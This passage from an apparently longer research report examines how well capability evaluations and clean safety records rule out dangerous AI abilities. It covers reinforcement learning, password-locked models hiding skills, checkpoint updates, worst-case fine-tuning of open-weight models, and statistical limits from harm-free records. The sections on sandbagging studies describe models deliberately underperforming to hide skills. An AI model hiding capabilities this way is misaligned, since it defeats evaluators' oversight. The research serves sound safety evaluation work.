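They then trained the model in two stages on 742 puzzles. In the first stage, the model earned partial credit for each test its program passed, and it learned to solve a puzzle occasionally. In the second, it earned credit only for complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

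A skill that appears once in 100,000 attempts would also have scored zero before training, so the result doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill entirely. But an evaluator who had relied on 128 attempts would have concluded that the model couldn't solve the puzzles. In related tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, training carried over to harder versions and to combinations of familiar skills, but mostly not to problems that required a different kind of solution.

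The results may differ because some tasks were closer than others to what the models already knew. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with small models that they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The main training covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on those problems made the models more reliable but did not increase the share they could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised that share by up to 42 percentage points on harder problems.

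The models also needed some earlier exposure to the subject. Reinforcement learning carried over well to problems set in an unfamiliar context when that context made up 1% of the main training data, but not when it made up only 0.1% or was absent.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest repeating the process, because problems that were out of reach become reachable as the model improves. Testing the original model with many attempts may therefore show what one round of training can bring out, but not what several rounds can. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports a similar explanation, in which training on simple subtasks lets a model build longer chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when they sometimes earn a reward on them.

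Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions, is less disputed. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model stayed well ahead of the original at every number of attempts, so it had gained something that repeated sampling from the original did not bring out. Old open-weight models therefore gain a better potential teacher each time a better model appears.

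Anyone relying on a safety record has reason to be cautious, whichever side of the dispute is right. Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model's rare successes common, an attacker with one chance at a target benefits from that as much as from a new skill.

### Recovering skills that researchers hid

If an evaluator fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement, the model may lack the skill or the fine-tuning may have been too weak. Researchers can test elicitation methods by hiding a skill in a model and trying to recover it.

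Greenblatt and colleagues experimented with password-locked models in 2024. They trained a model of about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, criticism of faulty code and a toy task of combining simple functions.

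Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that needed long answers. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one part of a subject usually restored performance on the rest, even when the researchers had locked the parts with different passwords.

When trained on poor examples from a weak model, the locked model became better than that model but often stayed well below its own hidden level, even with more data. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

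Reinforcement learning without any good examples recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to learn from, and it failed completely when the locked model wrote random text.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden skill harder to find. The more robust of its two hiding methods was based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. On programming, only fine-tuning overcame this method. Prompts worked on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs, failed even there. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

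A larger study by AISI and others, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result. The researchers hid skills in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting did not reliably recover these skills, but training on one correct answer from the test in question restored full performance every time. Training on answers from other tests did not work, nor did training the model to refuse less. This is less encouraging than the transfer between subjects that Greenblatt and colleagues saw, because an evaluator who doesn't suspect a particular skill won't have an example of it to train on.

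Training on the single example sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything. An improvement after brief training is therefore good evidence that a model can do more than it showed, whether or not it was hiding that ability.

A deliberately hidden skill is an imperfect substitute for an undiscovered one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model may contain a simple switch, whereas a natural skill may depend on context in more complicated ways. They had also trained their models to be good at the task before hiding the skill, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. The locked models also imitated a weaker model's attempts, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on.

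To test the worry that the lock might be a simple switch, the researchers trained some very small models with the lock from the start. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as the others, though still not many.

The experimenters also knew what a good answer looked like. If a model can do something that no person can demonstrate, nobody has good examples to train it on. A natural skill could sometimes be easier to find, since nobody has trained the model to suppress it. But most of these differences make the experiments look more successful than a real search would be.

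### Updated checkpoints under one name

A developer can change a model's weights without changing its name. It may also keep training the model after giving evaluators a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to test.

After AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, it received a newer checkpoint and ran it on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model, including the earlier checkpoint, had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what the best AI can do.

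Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The ranges also have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network. But someone who had read only AISI's first report would have believed that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower.

Updates also make a model's record of use harder to interpret. If a model has gone ten months without a serious incident and the developer replaced the weights after nine, only the last month is direct evidence about the current version. An update can make a model safer or less safe, so the older evidence may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. To be useful, a safety record has to identify the checkpoint as well as the model's name.

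### Worst-case fine-tuning of open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose which modified versions people use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing should therefore include the changes a malicious person could feasibly make. Before the release in August 2025, OpenAI had its own researchers fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

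Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not enough money to build a similar model from scratch. The researchers used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

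The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model without public weights, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. On four external tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with a browser.

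In cybersecurity, fine-tuning barely helped. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No version completed a simulated network attack without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and choosing among several possible actions added no more than four points. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the exercises at least once.

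They give two reasons for the difference. The model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, which OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to overcome. METR's 2024 result for GPT-4 fits this explanation because OpenAI's own training had produced most of the improvement there too.

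OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release would add little to the danger from existing open-weight models. They had not fine-tuned those models, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger.

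The absolute estimate is less certain because the training data was small and incomplete, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody restored the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the main training. Wallace and colleagues also warn about judging each release only against the previous ones. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

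Removing knowledge before release could make later fine-tuning harder, because an attacker would have to teach the model a skill instead of drawing out one it already has. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biological data in gpt-oss's main training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering biohazard-related text out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning, compared with methods applied after the main training. Halving the data may still leave enough for the model to learn from.

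The same document says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate an open-weight model's worst-case behaviour. A developer's own fine-tuning study is a good guide to what a capable group could achieve with the methods available at the time, but a weaker guide to what people will achieve later.

### Why an open-weight release is permanent

A company that discovers a dangerous capability gain in a closed model can restrict access or shut the model down, as Dombrowski and colleagues note. It can also release a corrected version and stop serving the old one, so that every user moves to the new weights.

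None of this works once people have downloaded the weights. Tse and colleagues describe open release as a step that a company can take later but can't undo. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so it may not learn that someone has found a way to make the model more capable. If it does learn and publishes a correction, the correction helps only where people install it, and someone who wants the dangerous capability has no reason to.

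*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes precautions before release more important, especially now that open-weight models are much closer to the best closed ones. Tse and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend more cautious capability limits for open releases than for closed ones.

Because released weights remain available permanently, gains can also accumulate. An attacker can combine an old model with a newer scaffold, cheaper computing, examples from a stronger teacher model and somebody else's fine-tuned weights. In its study, OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the best methods it had in August 2025, but people will be able to apply the methods of 2028 to the same weights.

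## What a clean record shows when elicitation was weak

A record without serious harm is evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is. Their methods assume that future use will resemble past use, which stops being true when people get better at eliciting a model's capabilities.

### What a harmless record normally supports

Surgeons face this problem when nothing has yet gone wrong in a series of operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a formula for the largest risk that is still plausible. After n operations without a particular complication, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1%.

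This "rule of three" takes one line of algebra. If every operation carries the same independent risk p, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. If the risk were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of such series would include at least one complication. 3/n is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far below it.

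Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench is a public collection of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that answers all of them without harm probably has a harm rate below 0.57% on such prompts, or about one in 174. If a million sessions produced no harm, the limit would be 3 in a million.

Pierre-Simon Laplace explains the rule of succession in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If something has happened n times in a row, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen again. Laplace counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history, each with a sunrise, and so put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. After a million harmless sessions with an AI model, the same rule gives a chance of about one in a million that the next session will cause harm.

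Confidence that a record will stay clean falls quickly as the period ahead gets longer. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) gives the probability that all N trials will turn out the same way, when the first m already have, as (m + 1)/(N + 1). After a million harmless sessions, the chance that the next nine million will all be harmless is therefore only about 10%.

Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every possible probability is equally likely. That implies a 50% chance of harm in the first session, which is implausibly high for a chatbot. Laplace knew that the rule ignored other knowledge, and he added that the odds of a sunrise were far higher for someone who understood why the sun rises.

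Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for computer programs. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Some equipment on civil aircraft must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with only the program's failure-free record to go on would have to watch it run for a billion hours to expect a billion hours of safe running. Any greater confidence must come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how engineers designed and checked the program.

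### The assumptions behind these rules

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that IEC 61508, an international engineering standard, attaches to this kind of reasoning. The mix of test cases must match the mix in real operation, the tests must be independent, and the testers must have a reliable way to detect failures.

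A nuclear reactor's protection system can come close to meeting these conditions. At Sizewell B in England, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that the system would fail in at most one of every 1,000 emergencies. The correct response was always to shut the reactor down, so a failure was obvious. The system also normally resets after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next.

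Sessions with an AI model are much less independent. If 1,000 people paste the same weak prompt into a chatbot, they have tested little more than that one prompt. Kaur estimates the effective number of tests with a standard correction, dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts. The limit on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to about 2%, although Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate.

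The hazard rate also has to stay the same. Laplace pointed out that if someone changes the coin before every throw, earlier throws can't be used to predict the next one. A new scaffold or a larger token budget can change the hazard rate even when the weights stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from measurements in another.

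### The chance that the record would have shown harm

Bayes' rule offers a way to account for weak elicitation. Let q be the probability that the record would have shown harm if the model had the dangerous capability. If a model without the capability always produces a clean record, then:

odds of capability after a clean record = odds before × (1 − q)

Suppose someone starts out thinking the model is equally likely to have the capability or lack it. If q is 0.9, a clean record lowers the odds that the model has the capability from 1 to 0.1, a probability of about 9%. If q is 0.05, the odds fall only to 0.95, a probability of about 49%. The table shows how the result depends on q and the starting probability.

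| q | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 43% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 2.7% | 20% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

When q is 0.05, nearly all the confidence in the model's safety comes from the starting probability. A developer that started out 90% sure its model was harmless is hardly any surer after such a clean record.

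For the history of use, q is the product of three probabilities:

q = P(someone elicits the capability) × P(someone then uses it harmfully) × P(someone notices)

Suppose there was a 50% chance that anyone elicited the capability, a 20% chance that anyone who did so used it for harm, and a 50% chance that the harm came to light. Then q is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.05. If elicitation had been certain to succeed, q would have been only 0.1, and a clean record would still have left the probability of capability at 47%. A record of use can therefore be weak evidence even when elicitation was good, because few people wanted to do harm or nobody was looking for harm.

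In an evaluation, testers attempt the dangerous task on purpose and check the result, so the last two probabilities are close to 1. The record's value then depends almost entirely on how well the testers elicited the capability.

Whether anyone notices a harm affects the evidence, but not the chance that the harm occurs. With the same invented numbers, the chance of harm in the first year, as estimated at the start, was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%, where the first 0.5 is the chance that the model has the capability. Now suppose the year ends with a clean record, and elicitation improves so much that it is certain to succeed the next year. The clean record lowers the first factor slightly, to 0.49, but better elicitation doubles the second, from 0.5 to 1. The estimated chance of harm in the second year is therefore 0.49 × 1 × 0.2, or about 10%.

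Kaur uses a more general formula when a test sometimes produces a harmful result from an acceptable model too. If q₁ is the chance of such a result from a dangerous model and q₀ the chance from an acceptable one, a clean result multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean result cuts the odds of danger to one ninth. If q₀ is also 0.9, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged because the test produces harmful results equally often from both kinds of model. Kaur therefore argues that a high attack success rate alone doesn't show that a test is informative.

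To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the capability. The experiments described earlier, in which researchers hid skills in models and then tried to recover them, used such controls. In some of them, prompting missed skills that training recovered, so a clean result from prompting alone would have been much weaker evidence, at least for skills hidden in that way. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their tests succeed on them.

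Repeating a weak test helps if the attempts are independent. With q at 0.05 per attempt, 45 independent clean results would lower the odds tenfold, about as much as one clean result with q at 0.9. But attempts that use the same scaffold may all fail for the same reason, and then the 45th adds almost nothing to the first. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as an attempt. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial. To replicate it, a different expert would have to start from scratch.

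### A record with weak and strong sessions

A large total can hide how few sessions involved strong elicitation. Suppose people have used a model in a million sessions and nobody has found any harm. If they used simple prompts in 990,000 of those sessions, only 10,000 involved strong elicitation, such as a well-matched scaffold and a large token budget.

If we pool all the sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million on the harm rate. The strong sessions on their own support only a looser limit of 3 in 10,000. Suppose strong elicitation becomes easy and half of all future sessions use it. The overall harm rate could then be as high as 1.5 in 10,000 from those sessions alone, which is 50 times the pooled limit. Over the next million sessions, that would mean up to about 150 harms instead of 3.

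Bishop and Povyakalo derived the general formula for use in testing equipment such as reactor protection systems. When the mix of cases changes, the limit rises by a factor equal to the largest ratio of any class's future share to its share of the tests. Here the strong sessions go from 1% to 50%, so the factor is 50. The new limit is the same as if only 20,000 of the million sessions had been run, the 10,000 strong ones and 10,000 weak ones to match the new mix.

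Nine million more weak sessions would lower the pooled limit to 3 in 10 million but leave the limit for strong sessions at 3 in 10,000. If half of future sessions were strong, the pooled limit would be 500 times too low.

Something similar has happened in conventional software testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made much longer tests practical. As the number of tests grew, other doubts became more important, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy.

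A small number of well-chosen tests can make a large difference. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests, only six of which cover the rarest class of case. If that class turns out to make up about 10% of real cases instead of 0.2%, the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 4%. With 300 extra tests of that class, it would have risen only to 0.22%.

A clean record places no statistical limit on how often a model will cause harm under kinds of elicitation that nobody has tried, such as next year's scaffold. Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks, where clean results on one set of prompts place no limit on the harm rate for another set unless there is some reason to connect the two. For a new scaffold, that reason has to come from evidence about how much scaffolds usually change a model's performance.

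A developer may not know how many of its past sessions involved strong elicitation. It can count tokens and tool calls, but it can't easily tell whether a user had a good method. With an open-weight model, it usually can't even count the sessions.

### Threshold and continuous hazards

Whether past use gives warning depends on how harm grows with capability. A continuous hazard rises gradually, causing a few harms at first and more later. A threshold hazard stays at zero until the model reaches a certain level of capability.

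Multi-stage attacks show how similar the two can look. Suppose an attack has four stages, the model has the same chance of success at each, and a failure at any stage ends the attempt. The figures in the table are again invented.

| Success at each stage | Attempts per 1,000 that pass two stages | Attempts per 1,000 that pass all four |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 40 | 1.6 |
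| 50% | 250 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 640 | 410 |

If a model has a 10% chance of success at each of an attack's four stages, 1,000 attempts have about a 90% chance of producing no completed attack, so a record that counts only completed attacks will probably be clean. If better elicitation raises success at each stage to 50%, completed attacks become 625 times as common. The model then looks as if it has crossed a threshold, although its success rate at each stage rose only fivefold.

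The partial successes give warning long before a completed attack becomes likely. Even at 10%, about ten attempts in 1,000 get through two stages, and anyone who records them can see the number rise. Engineers use near misses the same way. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that safety analysts would usually prefer to count every potential accident, but sometimes have to rely on serious accidents because those are the ones people report.

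If small and large harms occur in a fixed ratio, the absence of small ones is especially reassuring. Suppose minor intrusions happen 100 times for every serious one. A million sessions without a minor intrusion would limit the rate of minor ones to 3 in a million and the rate of serious ones to 3 in 100 million. This inference works only if the small harms have the same cause as the large ones. A chatbot's rude answers, for example, can't be used to predict whether it can break into a network.

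Extrapolation fails when a necessary skill is missing. Suppose the model always fails the third of the four stages because it lacks a skill that stage requires. Observers may see more and more attempts reach the third stage, but they can't use that trend to predict when the model will get past it. If the missing skill belongs to the first stage, they won't see even partial successes. Fine-tuning that supplies the skill can then turn a long run of zeros into frequent success, as it did with the robot puzzles described earlier.

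Better elicitation can also change the rules of the task, such as how many attempts the agent gets. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied evaluations that start an agent from a prepared position at each stage of a dangerous task. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. The researchers asked how many attempts it could make in real use before this record no longer supported the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task was at most 1%.

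The record supports the claim for at least 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. A scaffold that saves an agent's work could make the same 40 failures much less reassuring. Both figures also rest on the assumption that the agent will never do better at a stage in real use than it did in the tests. The tests cannot check this assumption, and later gains in elicitation could make it false.

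Littlewood and Strigini explain why extrapolation is harder for software than for physical structures. An engineer can put far more weight on a bridge than it will ever carry, and if it holds, it should be safe under normal traffic. This works only if the engineer can increase the stress and the structure responds to it smoothly. Software usually meets neither condition, because it fails on particular combinations of events. In one study they cite, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

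AI models' performance may be somewhat easier to extrapolate, since success on some tasks rises steadily with the token budget. On those tasks, testers can use a larger budget as a kind of overload test. But this test shows only what larger budgets can bring out, and fine-tuning might add a skill that no budget would have revealed.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell illustrated failed extrapolation with a chicken that expects food from the farmer every morning until the morning he wrings its neck. A farmer who plans to kill the chicken feeds it just as reliably as one who doesn't, so q was zero on every earlier day and the meals were no evidence about his plans.

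AI evaluation differs from the chicken's situation in several ways. Evaluators search for dangerous capabilities, so q is above zero even when their methods are weak. They can also measure how well those methods work, whereas the chicken could not investigate the farmer. The farmer had already decided to kill the chicken, but a released model may have no dangerous capability to find.

### The objection that the argument proves too much

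If the mere possibility of later gains were enough to dismiss a clean record, the same reasoning would seem to dismiss every clean record. A bridge that has stood for 50 years might fall under a load nobody has tried, and a common medicine might prove poisonous in a combination nobody has taken. People reasonably rely on such records, so an argument that rejects them all must be wrong.

Under the Bayesian calculation, a clean record can still be good evidence, because q can be high. A bridge's record is good evidence when thousands of lorries have already crossed it with close to the loads it will carry next year. A medicine's record is good evidence about the usual dose but much weaker evidence about ten times that dose. An AI model's record should be similarly discounted only when later use is likely to draw out much more capability than earlier use did.

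Kaur's calculations show that a clean result on an ordinary benchmark can be strong evidence about common harms but is nearly useless for rare ones. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers at a certain rate with one that does so half as often, and assumes the two are equally likely at the start. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the worse model to about 7%. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. If the higher rate were 1 in 100,000, it would take clean results on about 139,000 prompts to halve the odds of the worse model.

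Medicine went through a similar change. As Kaur recounts, regulators once approved drugs based on small trials in which nobody had noticed any harm. After disasters such as thalidomide, they began to require trials large enough to detect the relevant harms, without concluding that trials were worthless.

Littlewood and Strigini corrected a similar misreading in 2011. Other writers had cited their 1993 paper for a fixed limit on how reliable anyone could show software to be, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They replied that they had set no such limit and that applying one to all systems would be absurd. The reliability anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

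### Possible gains and likely gains

A gain in elicitation is only a possibility, so the risk calculation should include its probability. Suppose a clean record leaves a 49% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and there is a 10% chance that next year's methods would elicit it if it exists. The chance that the capability emerges next year is then about 5%, so treating the model as 49% likely to become dangerous next year would overstate the risk tenfold.

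Using the worst plausible figure at every step causes the same problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations or decisions. It recommends using all the available information about an event that has not yet happened, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". In the mixed-sessions example, 1.5 in 10,000 is the highest rate that is still plausible given the strong sessions, so planning for 150 harms as if someone had predicted them would be a mistake.

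The same principle rules out assuming that no gain will occur. Researchers have already measured large gains from better scaffolds and larger budgets for some models and tasks, and a forecaster who leaves these out is also ignoring information.

The starting probability also needs to be set honestly. An even chance is convenient for illustration, but it would be far too high for a small model that can't write a working program, and perhaps too low for one that has already passed most stages of a dangerous task.

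### Unchanged conditions and the size of the correction

A clean record is still good evidence about use that stays the same, and it can be very strong evidence when combined with other reasons for confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider a simple self-driving vehicle, such as a truck in a closed mine, whose operators are initially 90% sure that it has no dangerous design fault. After a period of operation without a mishap, the probability that it will complete five times as much further operation without one is at least 94%. An observer with no prior knowledge, using the 1993 formula, would put that probability at 17%.

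Their result holds only if neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. Growth in use also shortens the time the result covers, even if each trip is as safe as before, because the fivefold margin is in distance. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, a year of harmless operation supports the same confidence for only about the next 1.45 years, instead of five. AI services that gain users quickly face the same problem.

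Bishop and colleagues point out that records from older versions of a vehicle can still be useful after an upgrade. If the upgrade can only make the vehicle safer, the older record will at worst be too pessimistic. But better elicitation of dangerous capabilities makes the older record too optimistic.

Conditions stay the same for an AI model only if the methods available to attackers do too. Redwood Research's essay on elicitation argues that testers of a fixed deployment need to show only that their red team is more capable than the attackers it represents. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and skill than all the likely lone terrorists combined. Redwood Research doubts that any red team could represent the whole machine-learning research community, whose new methods may make a released model more dangerous over time. A red team's clean result is therefore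 good evidence about attacks that use methods available at the time of the test.

Even when conditions change, measured gains limit how far anyone should discount the record. Suppose a record supports a limit of 1 in 10 million on the chance that an agent completes a four-stage attack, and the largest gain measured on similar tasks doubles the chance of success at each stage. The limit would then rise 16-fold, to 1.6 in a million, which may still be low enough to justify release. If the chance of success at each stage could rise tenfold, the limit would rise 10,000-fold, to 1 in 1,000.

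How much a clean record shows also depends on the length of the task. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a larger token budget lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, to 14 hours. A clean record at the smaller budget is therefore weak evidence that these models can't carry out an attack that would take an expert ten hours. It is much better evidence that they can't carry out one that would take an expert 500 hours, which is far beyond even the longer time horizon.

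These limits apply only to methods that somebody has measured on similar tasks, alone and in combination. The correction is therefore most uncertain for open-weight models, which people can keep modifying with new methods.

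## Whether public use finds what evaluations miss

Evaluators usually have a few weeks with a model and try it in a handful of scaffolds. After release, very many people use it for months, in their own scaffolds and on problems no evaluator thought of. Their use amounts to a far larger search for capabilities than any laboratory could run. The objection is that somebody would have noticed by now if a released model could do much more than it has shown.

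### Where a mass search works

The scale of public use makes the objection serious. Anthropic's study of how people work with Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Outsiders also correct official results. For example, Nicholas Carlini told the CORE-Bench team within a week that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in another scaffold.

Evaluators already rely partly on public use. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses that judgement, includes general impressions from the model's public deployment in its evidence.

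*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task once is enough to prove that a model can do it. If users report no successes, the model may still be able to do the task, because the people who could have got it to succeed may not have tried or may have kept quiet.

Public use is best at finding capabilities that are profitable, easy to check and openly reported. Coding is all three. Companies earn money from better coding agents, a program either passes its tests or fails them, and scaffold developers publish high scores to attract customers. If a different scaffold could double a popular model's performance on ordinary coding, a competitor would probably find it within months. Good scaffolds differ only slightly on familiar coding tasks, as we would expect if developers had already found the large gains.

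Suppose a million people use a model for work that could reveal a coding skill, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of discovering it. If their attempts are independent, at least one person will almost certainly find it, but if only one discoverer in ten publishes, the chance that the public hears about it is about 63%.

Suppose that only 200 users know enough to test for a specialised laboratory skill, and each has a 1% chance of discovering it. The chance that at least one finds it is still 87%. But if only one in twenty of those who find it would publish, the chance that the public hears about it is less than 10%. Adding ten million users who lack the expertise would not change either probability.

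### Capabilities that users may not find

Rare expertise matters because a user has to recognise a successful result as well as produce one. A novice who gets a correct answer to a hard question about laboratory work can't tell it from a plausible wrong one. An expert could, but may decide that the result is too dangerous to publish.

People are less likely to try expensive runs unless they expect to profit from them. A billion-token run costs about $1,200 at the prices described earlier. A software company might pay that to have a program rebuilt, but few people would pay it to find out whether a model can do something with no commercial use. A well-funded attacker might pay it, but would have strong reason to keep the result secret.

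A capability can stay hidden even when many people use it, if they conceal what they do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned in that period. The users had no reason to tell anyone what had worked, so the public learned about their methods only because Anthropic investigated and published its findings. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer can do this.

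Safeguards also limit what ordinary users explore. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models have safeguards that block prohibited cyber requests, and people doing legitimate defensive work can apply for wider access through a verification programme. Months of harmless public use are therefore weaker evidence about how the same model would behave without those safeguards, for example if its weights were stolen. If a developer offers a model only to selected partners, the public can hardly explore it at all.

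### The dispute over an overhang

In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about whether existing models had an "overhang", a large store of unused capability. Those who believed in one pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. When it was released, nobody knew most of what people would later get it to do. Companies had since hurried from each model to the next, putting far more work into improving the newest ones than into exploring the old ones.

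They also rejected the demand for examples of undiscovered uses. A critic's failure to think of one today shows little, because people in 2020 couldn't have listed GPT-3's later uses either. To rule out an overhang, evaluators would have to be better at eliciting capabilities than engineers will be over the next several years.

Their opponents replied that the situation had changed since GPT-4 because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on large numbers of tasks with checkable answers. This should draw out most of the easily reached capabilities on similar tasks, at least at the computing budgets used in training. Some opponents also argued from experience that models fail on unfamiliar code because they reason badly, which a scaffold can only partly fix. If a model succeeds only with a very detailed prompt, the person who wrote the prompt has solved part of the task.

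One sceptic of the overhang accepted that huge run-time budgets might give today's models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but thought this would cost too much to be practical. AISI's later results on cybersecurity tasks support that estimate but not the objection about cost. The larger token budget made the best models' time horizon seven times longer, an increase that would take about 13 months at the rate of progress AISI had measured with the smaller budget. An attempt cost around $10, much less than 14 hours of an expert's time.

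The two camps disagreed less about tasks with no automatic check. Several sceptics accepted that models might be capable of much more than they had shown in work such as running a small business, because developers had put less effort into it than into coding. One suggested using a model's performance on the tasks it was trained on as a cautious estimate of what it could do on messier ones. That sceptic also thought it plausible that a large effort could get considerably more help with biological weapons from existing models, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem.

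Reinforcement learning and public use are also likely to miss the same capabilities. Training needs answers that a program can score, and users make the fastest progress when they can see whether an attempt worked. If a capability stayed hidden in training because nobody could score it, users will probably struggle to recognise it too. If both fail to find a capability, that is therefore weaker evidence of its absence than two independent failures would be.

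### Bringing older models up to today's level

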